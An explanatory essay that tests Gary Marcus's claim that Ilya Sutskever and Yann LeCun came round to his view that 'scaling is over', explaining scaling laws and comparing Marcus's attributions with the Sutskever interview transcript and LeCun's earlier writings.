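# Gary Marcus's claim that Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun came round to "scaling is over"

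## What Marcus wrote, and what "scaling is over" can mean

"Scaling is over" is a slogan about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. From about 2020, AI companies improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with much the same method. During those years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that scaling would not lead to human-level AI. In late November 2025, he published the newsletter post *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, which presented an interview with Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known builders of LLMs, as confirmation of his critique and counted Yann LeCun among the researchers who shared it. Whether Sutskever and LeCun do share it depends on what the slogan means, and people use it for at least four claims.

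Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Since the 1990s he has argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or structured knowledge. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the current boom in neural networks, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company that has raised $3 billion. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and worked at Meta for twelve years. On November 12, Olson (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company. He is now executive chairman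 of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

### Training and scaling laws

An LLM takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of its training, an algorithm goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later stages make the model useful to people. In one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can scale RL too, because it also uses computing power. The company can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which researchers call test-time compute. In 2025, "scaling" might therefore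 refer to any of these, though most of the argument concerns pre-training.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or computing power. The best-known ones come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded the "loss", an error measure that is low when a model has given high probability to the tokens that actually followed. When they spent each budget of computing power in the most efficient way, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

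loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million times as much. If a model starts with a loss of 3.0, three successive tenfold increases in compute lower it to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each step reduces the loss a little less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute.

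So diminishing returns were part of the law from the start. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale." If the next tenfold increase in scale lowers the loss less than the last one did, that is what the law predicts. A departure from the law would mean that a bigger model's loss sat above the curve. They saw no such departure in their data, but they expected one eventually, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. They also noticed that if two of their curves are extended far enough, the loss predicted from compute drops below what the available training data could support. They estimated that this happens at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws had to break down by then.

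The law also leaves open whether a lower loss makes a model more useful, which is what most people care about. Kaplan and colleagues left this question for later work and suspected that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. An 11% cut in loss could matter very little or a great deal. They also had no solid theory of why the curves have this shape, and theorists are still working on one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) describes explanations from first principles as limited even in simple settings.

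### Four claims under one slogan

With that in hand, it is possible to separate what someone might mean by announcing that scaling is over.

- The diminishing-returns claim: each further multiple of pre-training compute and data buys less useful improvement. This is a claim about price, and models can go on getting better for as long as somebody pays.
- The stall claim: current methods will stop producing substantial improvement. Evidence can count against this one fairly quickly, since every much better model that comes out of the same methods is a problem for it.
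- The insufficiency claim: current methods, however much companies enlarge them, will not reach human-level intelligence without new ideas. Years of improvement would not refute it, because it concerns where the road ends.
- The remedy claim: the missing ideas are the ones Marcus advocates, namely neurosymbolic methods and more innateness, meaning structure that a learner has before any experience.

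A few of these claims imply others. If progress stalls short of human level, then current methods were insufficient, and if a remedy is needed, then something is missing. The reverse doesn't follow. An investor can grant that returns are diminishing and still think the remaining distance is affordable. A researcher can hold that LLMs will never be enough and still expect them to improve for years. Sutskever took roughly that position three days after his interview, when he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Two people can also agree that new ideas are necessary while each thinks the other's ideas are hopeless.

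### Marcus's critique from 2018 to early 2025

The oldest text that Marcus cites in his favour against Sutskever is *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018), which predates the scaling laws by two years. It listed ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its weak transfer to new situations and its inability to distinguish causation from correlation. Marcus traced many of them to poor generalization, meaning poor handling of cases unlike the training examples. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers that were not in their training data, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Adding more units and layers made no difference.

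Marcus made the insufficiency claim when he concluded from this that the field had to look to "different kinds of solutions" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems. He also made the remedy claim, recommending hybrids of neural networks and symbols and pointing to the innate machinery of human minds as a source of hypotheses, though he listed better unsupervised learning and harder tests as well. He made the stall claim only in a hedged form, writing that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall." He did not discuss the returns from enlarging a language model in the paper, and could hardly have done so in January 2018.

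Marcus took on scaling four years later in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He argued that the scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension, and that they are observations that might not hold forever, much like Moore's law in computer chips. Both points were fair, and Kaplan's team had conceded something close to each. Marcus then suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns." His evidence was research from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but faltered on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. This is the sense of diminishing returns that matters, because it concerns usefulness, which the 2020 law did not cover. The essay went on to recommend hybrid systems.

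Marcus's later descriptions of the essay are firmer than the essay itself. In the November 2025 post on Sutskever, he wrote that he had "explicitly argued" that the Kaplan laws would eventually reach a point of diminishing returns. That is an odd prediction, because those laws have diminishing returns built into them. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM suggested that LLMs were entering a period of diminishing returns, Marcus answered that he had coined the phrase in the 2022 essay, and that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. But Kaplan's team had used the same words about language models in 2020, and the AI researcher François Chollet had used them about deep learning in 2017, in a remark Marcus quoted at the start of his own 2018 paper. His description of the essay as being about AGI is a bigger problem, because it turns a claim that gains would shrink into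 a claim about where they would end.

By February 2025, Marcus had shifted his emphasis to the end point, arguing in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a commentary for Fortune, that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (Marcus, 2025). He quoted Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The claim that scaling is insufficient is substantial because it contradicts views like this one. The rest of the article is more measured than its headline. Marcus wrote that more compute and data no longer brought the massive returns they once had, and that companies were making mild improvements without curing unreliability. He allowed that test-time compute would help for a while on some kinds of problems, and that scaling "may be part of the solution."

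Less than two months later, on the day Meta released Llama 4, Marcus published *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (Marcus, 2025). The title draws on a sentence he quoted from the machine-learning author Andrei Burkov, "Model and data size scaling are over." Burkov complained that an enormous amount of text and two trillion parameters had not made Llama 4 better than smaller "reasoning" models, which are LLMs trained further, largely by RL, to work through problems step by step. This is decent evidence for diminishing returns from pre-training but poor evidence for a stall, since the smaller models had pulled ahead through another of the industry's current methods. Marcus's own sentence, "Scaling has run out (like I said it would)," was broader and, taken literally, is the stall claim.

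### The posts of November 2025 to January 2026

The claim that Sutskever and LeCun came round appears in four posts from the following winter, though not always in the same form.

Marcus wrote about LeCun first, in a post attacking him. On Friday, November 14, 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a profile of LeCun under the headline *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years*. Marcus replied with *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, which mentions reactions from that Saturday and Sunday morning and so dates from November 16 at the earliest. He accused LeCun of taking credit for five ideas that others had had first, including the critique of LLMs, the critique of scaling and the use of world models (internal representations of how a system's surroundings work, used to predict and plan). Marcus named himself as probably the first critic of both LLMs and scaling. By his account, LeCun was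 still promoting Meta's language models in November 2022 and "only fully changed his mind a few weeks later," around the launch of ChatGPT. Even on Marcus's dating, then, LeCun had held his view for almost three years when Sutskever gave his interview.

That interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, came out on Tuesday, November 25, the same day as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Marcus's post followed within days and relied on summaries of this kind. Sutskever's name mattered because he had been so closely identified with scale. MacKenzie, in *AI's Scale*, describes him as agreeing with his former teacher Geoffrey Hinton that early neural networks had disappointed mainly because they were too small. According to Marcus, Sutskever was now saying that scaling was flattening out and that the field needed new techniques,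 and was even open to neurosymbolic methods and innateness. Marcus added that none of this should be surprising, because he had said essentially all of it in his own articles of 2018 and 2022. He was thus crediting Sutskever with at least three of the four claims, including the remedy.

The same post contains his clearest hedge. "Of course it ain't over til it's over," he wrote, and perhaps pure scaling would "somehow magically" yet do what Sutskever, LeCun, Chollet, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and he himself "no longer think it could." Marcus never thought it could, so the "no longer" is loose, and it is weak evidence that he meant to date a change of mind in anyone else on the list. He also admitted that progress had not stalled, granting that each bigger model "ekes out measurable improvements," though a few paragraphs earlier he had supposed, for the sake of argument,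 that LLMs had to some extent run their course.

In December, just after NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the machine-learning community "has finally started to come around," citing Sutton's keynote among his evidence. Here he was describing a whole field, but he had used similar words about LeCun much earlier, while LeCun was still at Meta. In the headline of ZDNET's interview *AI critic Gary Marcus*, LeCun is "finally coming around to the things I said years ago." The December claim is in some tension with Marcus's November post on LeCun, where he had pointed to a survey in which a wide majority of researchers already doubted that LLMs would reach AGI. Perhaps in December he meant a narrower group, the people who build the models. Of the idea that scaling would get all the way to AGI he wrote: "I said it would never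 work. It didn't." But the fact that scaling hasn't reached AGI yet is not enough to show that it never will. He closed with the remedy claim, calling for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causality.

In January 2026, after the Financial Times interviewed LeCun about his departure from Meta, Marcus sided with his old opponent in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*. He wrote that LeCun was right to leave and right to doubt LLMs, as hundreds of researchers now did, "even prominent machine learning insiders like Sutskever and Sutton." But he expected LeCun's company to fail. Marcus thinks a world model has to contain explicit, structured knowledge about things like space, time and causality, and he wrote that LeCun was building "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network." He thus agreed with LeCun on the insufficiency claim but not on the remedy claim.

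## What Sutskever said about scaling, and what he did not say

Patel published a full transcript of the interview in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The interview lasts a little over an hour and a half, and much of it is about other topics, such as how to make very powerful AI safe. The times given here mark the start of Sutskever's speaking turn, so the remark itself may come a minute or two later.

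### Why he thinks the age of scaling has ended

At 19:00 Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into periods. From 2012 to 2020, researchers tinkered and hoped for interesting results. Then, because of the scaling laws and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, everyone decided to scale, and the industry did so until 2025. He said these dates were approximate. Now, he said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

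Part of his explanation is about money. With pre-training, a company knew that putting more compute and data into a bigger network would produce a better model. Investors in research have no such assurance, since all they can do is send researchers off to come up with something. But pre-training needs data, and Sutskever was saying that the finite supply of it will run out. That isn't a claim that the scaling law has failed, and he even allowed that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training with its Gemini models.

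He also doubted that further scaling would help as much as people had hoped. With 100 times the scale, he said, things would be different "for sure," but he didn't think everything would be transformed. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase would cut prediction error by about a fifth, so his remark amounts to a guess about how much difference that reduction would make.

Companies have moved much of their compute to reinforcement learning. At 22:38 Sutskever repeated a claim from Twitter that they now use more compute for RL than for pre-training. RL can use so much because a model needs a lot of computing to work through a long task and learns relatively little from each attempt. He was reluctant to call this scaling and wondered whether it was the most productive use of the compute. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* says the claim, if true, is bad news for LLMs.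 While RL was a small share of training compute, a company could multiply it without adding much to the total. Once RL takes half of all training compute, using ten times as much RL makes the total five and a half times as large.

At 36:38 Sutskever complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies than ideas. He pointed out that his own 2012 image-recognition network needed only two graphics processors (GPUs), and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, used more than 64 GPUs, so new ideas can start with little compute. But he added that having much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the very best system.

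### Models that learn worse than people

At 24:35, Sutskever said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," and called this the most fundamental problem. Marcus quoted the sentence accurately. This is where the two men agree most closely, since in 2018 Marcus had traced many of deep learning's faults to poor generalization.

Sutskever gave an everyday example at 1:38. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug, and this can repeat indefinitely. Yet the same model does very well on hard tests. Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded. The other is that companies have to choose tasks for RL and take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the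 tests they want to do well on. If the models also generalize poorly, people can infer little from high scores about how well the models do ordinary work.

He then compared two students (6:08). One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He said the second student has the "it" factor before doing any practice.

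Marcus's example of networks that couldn't copy odd numbers illustrated a concern with cases outside the range of the training examples. Sutskever's complaint also covers how much training a skill takes and how robust the skill is afterwards. He said at 10:40 that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

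The one technical improvement he discussed at length was the value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going partway through a task. In RL as companies commonly do it, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. A value function would give a model a similar early signal, so that after a thousand steps down a bad path it could learn not to take that path again. Patel objected that, according to DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, such estimates might be hard to learn because a model can go in so many directions. Sutskever replied at 16:12, "This sounds like such lack of faith in deep learning." He said it might be difficult, but there was "nothing deep learning can't do."

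Sutskever said at 24:35 that value functions would make RL more efficient, but that anything a company can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. He did not offer them as the missing idea.

### "Peter out", and the post that followed

The line most favourable to Marcus comes in an answer about safety that begins at 1:04:10. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the passage at 1:06:10. Sutskever said that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out." His next sentence was "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'." Together, the two sentences plainly make the insufficiency claim, though the first alone would make the stall claim. He added that nobody knows how to build the "it" and that a lot depends on understanding how to make generalization reliable.

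Sutskever thinks the missing piece is a system that learns as people do. He doesn't much like the term AGI, because it suggests a machine that arrives already able to do everything, and by that standard "a human being is not an AGI" (46:47). He imagines something more like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result, he answered "5 to 20" years (1:22:26) but gave no argument for the range. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* complains, with some justice, that he says nobody knows how to build such systems but talks for most of the interview as if they were certain to arrive soon.

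Patel then asked what it would mean for the current approach to stall, and suggested revenues no higher than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever thought that even then the companies "could make a stupendous revenue," though perhaps not profits, because their products would be so alike (1:22:49). Marcus cited Sutskever in support of a gloomier forecast. He pointed to an estimate that big technology companies need $2 trillion in AI revenue by 2030, and wrote that if he and Sutskever were right about LLMs, the companies could reach that figure only with new ideas. Sutskever named no figure, so the two statements don't strictly conflict, but Marcus drew that inference himself.

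Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever posted a clarification on X. As The Decoder reported on November 28, he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall. But "something important," in the words *Highlights* quotes from the post, "will continue to be missing." The Decoder described this as walking back his comments about the end of scaling. *Highlights* replied that the interview had already made the point. The transcript mostly supports *Highlights*, since Sutskever had said that current methods would continue to improve. But he had also talked of methods petering out and had gone along with Patel's talk of a stall, which he ruled out in the post.

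Marcus very probably wrote his post before the clarification appeared. He called the interview "just-released" and cited a reaction to it from "Tuesday," and the clarification came out that Friday. His post still doesn't mention the clarification, and it is unclear whether he answered it elsewhere. The post would have needed only a small correction, since Marcus had conceded that models were still improving.

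### What Marcus attributed to him

Marcus also credited Sutskever with more specific views, and several of these are not in the transcript.

According to Marcus, Sutskever had just argued that the Kaplan scaling laws would reach a point of diminishing returns. Sutskever mentioned scaling laws once, as part of what set off the age of scaling. He also used the phrase "diminishing returns" once, at 1:29:02, when Patel asked about the benefit of running many copies of Sutskever. Marcus's paraphrase is still reasonable in substance, because someone who thinks that 100 times the scale would not transform much believes the useful returns are shrinking, regardless of how prediction error changes with scale.

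Marcus also wrote that Sutskever now recognised unsolved problems with hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), generalization, planning and reasoning. Sutskever discussed generalization at length but did not mention hallucinations or planning by models. The looping bug he described could perhaps count as a failure of reasoning, but he presented it as a puzzle about generalization and training.

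Marcus's claim about the remedy Sutskever favored has the least support in the transcript. Early in his post, Marcus described Sutskever as "even open to neurosymbolic techniques." Three paragraphs later, he made the stronger claim that Sutskever was arguing for neurosymbolic approaches to complement neural networks. The word "neurosymbolic" does not occur in the transcript, and Sutskever never proposed combining networks with explicit symbols or rules. The phrase "new inductive constraints," which Marcus put in quotation marks as Sutskever's term for built-in structure, is not in the transcript either. (An inductive constraint limits the patterns a learner will consider, and so shapes how it generalizes.) The phrase most likely came from somebody else's summary of the interview, which Marcus had embedded in his post.

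One could defend Marcus by pointing out that Sutskever refused to describe his own solution, which could include symbols. At 31:27 Sutskever said that he had many opinions about how to train models to learn like people, but that he couldn't discuss them freely. The ideas he said he admires point the other way, though. At 1:33:14 he listed three that he thinks draw on the brain correctly: the artificial neuron, learning from experience, and the distributed representation, in which a network stores a concept as a pattern across many neurons and not as a single symbol. These are the founding ideas of the neural-network tradition, and Marcus has argued throughout his career that they need supplementing.

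### Innateness

Marcus has a better case on innateness, because Sutskever did talk about what evolution builds into people. At 26:19 he suggested that evolution has given us a lot for vision, hearing and movement. Yann LeCun often points out that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, and Sutskever answered that they already have excellent vision when they start. He recalled being excited about cars at five, and was fairly sure that he could already recognise them well enough for driving, even though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house.

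He thinks evolution built in emotions too. He described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions (10:40). Sutskever suggested that emotions may adjust the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded. He said he felt strongly that social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing with others, are "baked in," but admitted he had no idea how genes could specify anything so abstract (1:11:36). He had once speculated that evolution picks out a fixed location in the brain, but he gave that up because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

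But when he turned to why people learn so well, he argued against this kind of explanation. Evolution might have supplied the answers in advance if people were good only at things their ancestors had done for millions of years, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are far too recent. He said that whatever makes people good at learning is probably "not so much a complicated prior," meaning a rich stock of built-in assumptions. A moment later, at 28:32, he concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period."

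How much this helps Marcus depends on how broadly one reads the word "innate". If it covers a better learning algorithm that people are born with, Sutskever is a nativist of sorts, but so is almost every AI researcher, since every network starts with a learning rule that its designers chose. Marcus wants more built in, including structure for things like space, time and causality. Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming counts against needing that structure, at least for the abilities he most wants to reproduce. He left the question open even for emotions, saying at 13:15 that a model could perhaps pick up something equivalent from pre-training.

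### When he changed his mind

Sutskever held a weak form of the insufficiency claim at least two and a half years before Marcus's post. In a 2023 interview, when Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel asked him whether generative models were the paradigm that would lead to AGI. Sutskever answered that the paradigm would go "really, really far" but was quite likely "not quite going to be the AGI form factor," and that its successor would probably integrate ideas from the past. He also said that the data situation was still quite good but that the data would run out at some point. He noted, much as Marcus had a year earlier, that a scaling law describes how well a model predicts the next word, and that the link between that and reasoning is complicated.

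Sutskever's tone in that interview was nevertheless very different. He disputed the idea that a model trained to predict human text could never surpass human performance. He argued that if it predicted well enough, one could ask it what a person of great insight would do, and it could extrapolate to somebody who doesn't exist. He expected a few more breakthroughs, but thought they would look obvious in hindsight and might well be a matter of recognizing the value of something already known. When Patel asked what could explain a disappointing 2030, Sutskever picked unreliability, but said he really didn't expect that outcome.

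By November 2024 Sutskever was much less confident in pre-training. Reuters reported him as saying that the results of scaling it up had plateaued. This is stronger than anything he told Patel a year later, though the wording was the reporters' paraphrase. Quoted directly, he called the 2010s the age of scaling, said the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery," and added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." In 2025, though, he assigned most of the 2010s to research. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* connects his remarks with a report in The Information about Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. Some OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

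A month later, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, he said pre-training in its existing form would end because there is only one internet to train on. He still had faith in neural networks. *Highlights* criticises the talk for claiming that a ten-layer network should be able to do any mental task a person can do in a tenth of a second. So if Sutskever came round to anything, he did it gradually and in public. He had given up on pre-training as the main route forward about a year before Marcus presented the interview as breaking news.

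Sutskever has said little in 2026, but what he has said is about scaling. NVIDIA (2026) announced on July 27 that it had invested in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and that its new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. This is largely consistent with what he told Patel at 40:22, that a company with a different approach doesn't need the largest possible computer to prove that it works. He now seems to believe that SSI is past that stage. Calcalist reported that the company contrasts its research direction with the industry's habit of simply building larger models.

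He has given one small hint about the direction. 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, cites a statement by Sutskever that SSI concentrates on neglected aspects of how the human brain works. That would suit a cognitive scientist like Marcus, but it is equally compatible with a better learning rule for an ordinary neural network. A month later, Globes published *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A headline is thin evidence about a secretive company, but if this one is right, Sutskever wants to scale another language model next.

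## What LeCun said about language models before and after leaving Meta

Sutskever's doubts about pre-training grew over several years, but it is hard to find a time when LeCun thought that larger language models would reach human-level intelligence. As evidence that LeCun once did, Marcus cites the fact that LeCun attacked his critiques from 2019, mocked the "wall" essay in 2022, and promoted Meta's science model Galactica that November. Marcus says LeCun fully changed his mind a few weeks later, after ChatGPT appeared.

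### What he said before Galactica

On October 27, 2020, four months after OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, LeCun criticised the model in a Facebook post. According to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), he called it entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help," but wrote that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon." The planes might break altitude records, he said, but getting to the moon would take a completely different approach.

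LeCun made the insufficiency claim two years before Galactica. His evidence was thin. It came from a set of medical tests by Nabla, a company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded, in which GPT-3 handled simple administrative tasks but gave reckless mental health advice. But his objection was more general. Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post* quotes him as saying that GPT-3's knowledge was "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality."

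He said much the same throughout 2022. In May, after Nando de Freitas declared the game over, LeCun answered on Twitter that scaling was necessary but not sufficient. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* lists what he said was missing, including learning how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and predicting the effects of actions to plan. He concluded, "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how."

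In June he and Jacob Browning, a philosopher working at New York University, replied to Marcus's wall essay with *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They argued that critics of neural networks kept mistaking hurdles for walls. For example, critics had objected that the networks needed too much hand-labelled data, and then GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. Browning and LeCun also doubted Marcus's remedy, since researchers had worked on hybrids of networks and symbols since the 1980s without finding a decisive solution. Yet they also wrote that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up." LeCun was rejecting the stall claim and the remedy claim, so he could mock the idea of a wall and still think scaling insufficient.

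LeCun also posted a position paper that June, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which set out a different kind of system. ZDNET's interview with him about the paper, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, describes it as implying, without quite stating, that most of the big AI projects of the day would never reach human level. LeCun was blunter in the interview, naming "people who say scaling is enough" among those the paper would annoy. He also said, "We should scale," explaining that networks get better as they get bigger and that any system with common sense would probably be big.

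Browning and LeCun made the most categorical statement in August, in *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that language carries only a small part of human knowledge, and that people understand sentences because they already share a non-verbal understanding of the world. They concluded that a system that learned only from language could train until "the heat death of the universe" and still fall far short of human intelligence. LeCun therefore seems to have had little left to change his mind about in December.

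Marcus knew all this at the time. Replying to the June essay in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he wrote that LeCun and Browning seemed to agree with his own arguments when they acknowledged that scaling was not enough. The day after ZDNET published its September interview with LeCun, Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, called it "a tremendous victory" that someone so eminent had moved to his position. By October 24, ZDNET had also published an interview with Marcus, under a headline that described LeCun as "finally coming around." In it, Marcus said that his and LeCun's main point of agreement was "that scaling alone is not enough."

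Meta released Galactica on November 15, so Marcus had announced LeCun's conversion at least twice before it was complete by his own later account. The August essay is hard to reconcile with a partial conversion, though the word "fully" in the later account could suggest one.

The best evidence that LeCun once held a different view is the 2019 exchange, as recounted by Marcus. Marcus had argued that LLMs lacked cognitive models, his term for world models, and LeCun accused him of fighting a rear-guard battle. The accusation shows that LeCun was hostile to Marcus's critique, but not that he expected the models of 2019 to grow into human-level intelligence.

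### Galactica, and a harsher tone afterwards

LeCun tweeted that Galactica, a language model for scientists, would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything." Meta took down the public demo after three days of criticism, much of it about invented papers and false statements. LeCun complained that it was no longer possible "to have some fun by casually misusing it." *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticised his reaction. LeCun replied in the comments, describing Galactica as "a super predictive keyboard" that predicted what a scientist was about to type.

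The tweet oversold the product, because a predictive keyboard does less than a system that writes the paper. Marcus was also right to press the issue of reliability, which LeCun had dismissed. But both descriptions of the product are about its usefulness. A person can think a language model is a wonderful tool for writing papers and also think it will never be as intelligent as a cat, which is roughly what LeCun had told ZDNET about AI systems in September.

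LeCun's tone did change after ChatGPT. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus joked that LeCun had begun to channel him. In September 2022 LeCun had still allowed that giant models "may be a component of a future intelligent system." By April 2024 he was calling an LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence, though still useful, as The Next Web (2024) reported. On a podcast in the spring of 2025 he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," a remark Marcus quotes from The Wall Street Journal. He had said the same in 2020. But in October 2025, at a symposium at MIT, he predicted that world models would be the dominant kind of AI within three to five years, and that nobody in their right mind would then use LLMs of today's type. That forecast is also about whether LLMs will remain useful, and it goes well beyond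 the airplane comparison.

Marcus suspects that commercial rivalry explains the change, and the pattern partly supports Marcus. LeCun criticized OpenAI's model in 2020 and defended Meta's in 2022, and Fortune (2023) described Meta's two attempts at rivals to ChatGPT as "comparatively inauspicious." Rivalry might explain why LeCun became more outspoken, but it can't explain the view itself, which he had published before ChatGPT existed.

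In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), LeCun said that LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence and added, "I have said that from the beginning." That is accurate if "the beginning" means GPT-3, but the record for 2019 and GPT-2 doesn't support either him or Marcus very well.

### Who deserves the credit

Marcus has a better case on priority. In February 2020, eight months before LeCun compared scaling to building airplanes for a moon trip, Marcus wrote in *The Next Decade in AI* that waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever larger training corpora was "like waiting for a miracle." He doesn't use this as evidence on scaling in his November 2025 post. He writes there that he was probably the first to doubt pure scaling publicly, "back in 2022," and quotes the wall essay. LeCun's post came more than sixteen months before that essay,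 so Marcus's priority over LeCun rests on the 2020 article.

In September 2022, Marcus listed seven parallels between LeCun's ZDNET interview and his own earlier writing. In the most striking one, LeCun said that the field had built a ladder but wanted to go to the moon, and Marcus had written in The New Yorker in 2012 that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." The shared image is poor evidence of borrowing, because Marcus presented his line as a paraphrase of an old parable, and Browning and LeCun cite a version with a tree as an old AI adage. LeCun had also dismissed Marcus's 2018 paper as "mostly wrong" and four years later defended one of its main conclusions without mentioning the paper, which is more awkward for him.

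LeCun responded unfairly to Marcus, telling ZDNET that he had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. Marcus sent ZDNET a list of five, which it added to the interview. LeCun was more reasonable about his own paper, saying he claimed no priority on most of its contents. He also argued that credit belongs to everyone who helps turn an idea into a deployed system, and not just to whoever had the idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network pioneer who says LeCun's paper rehashes his work from the 1990s, replied that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising. That rule is sensible, and LeCun should have cited more people to follow it.

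In 2022 Marcus declined to accuse LeCun of plagiarism because he thought LeCun had "probably reached these conclusions honestly," but in November 2025 he accused him of "plagiarism of ideas." The 2025 post names many more researchers whom LeCun had neglected, but it gives no evidence that LeCun got his doubts about LLMs from Marcus.

### Leaving Meta

The Financial Times reported on November 11, 2025 that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) describes what had happened at the company that year. Its Llama 4 model had fallen short of expectations. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported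 to Wang. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had founded at Meta, was "dying a slow death" as the company put commercial teams first. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

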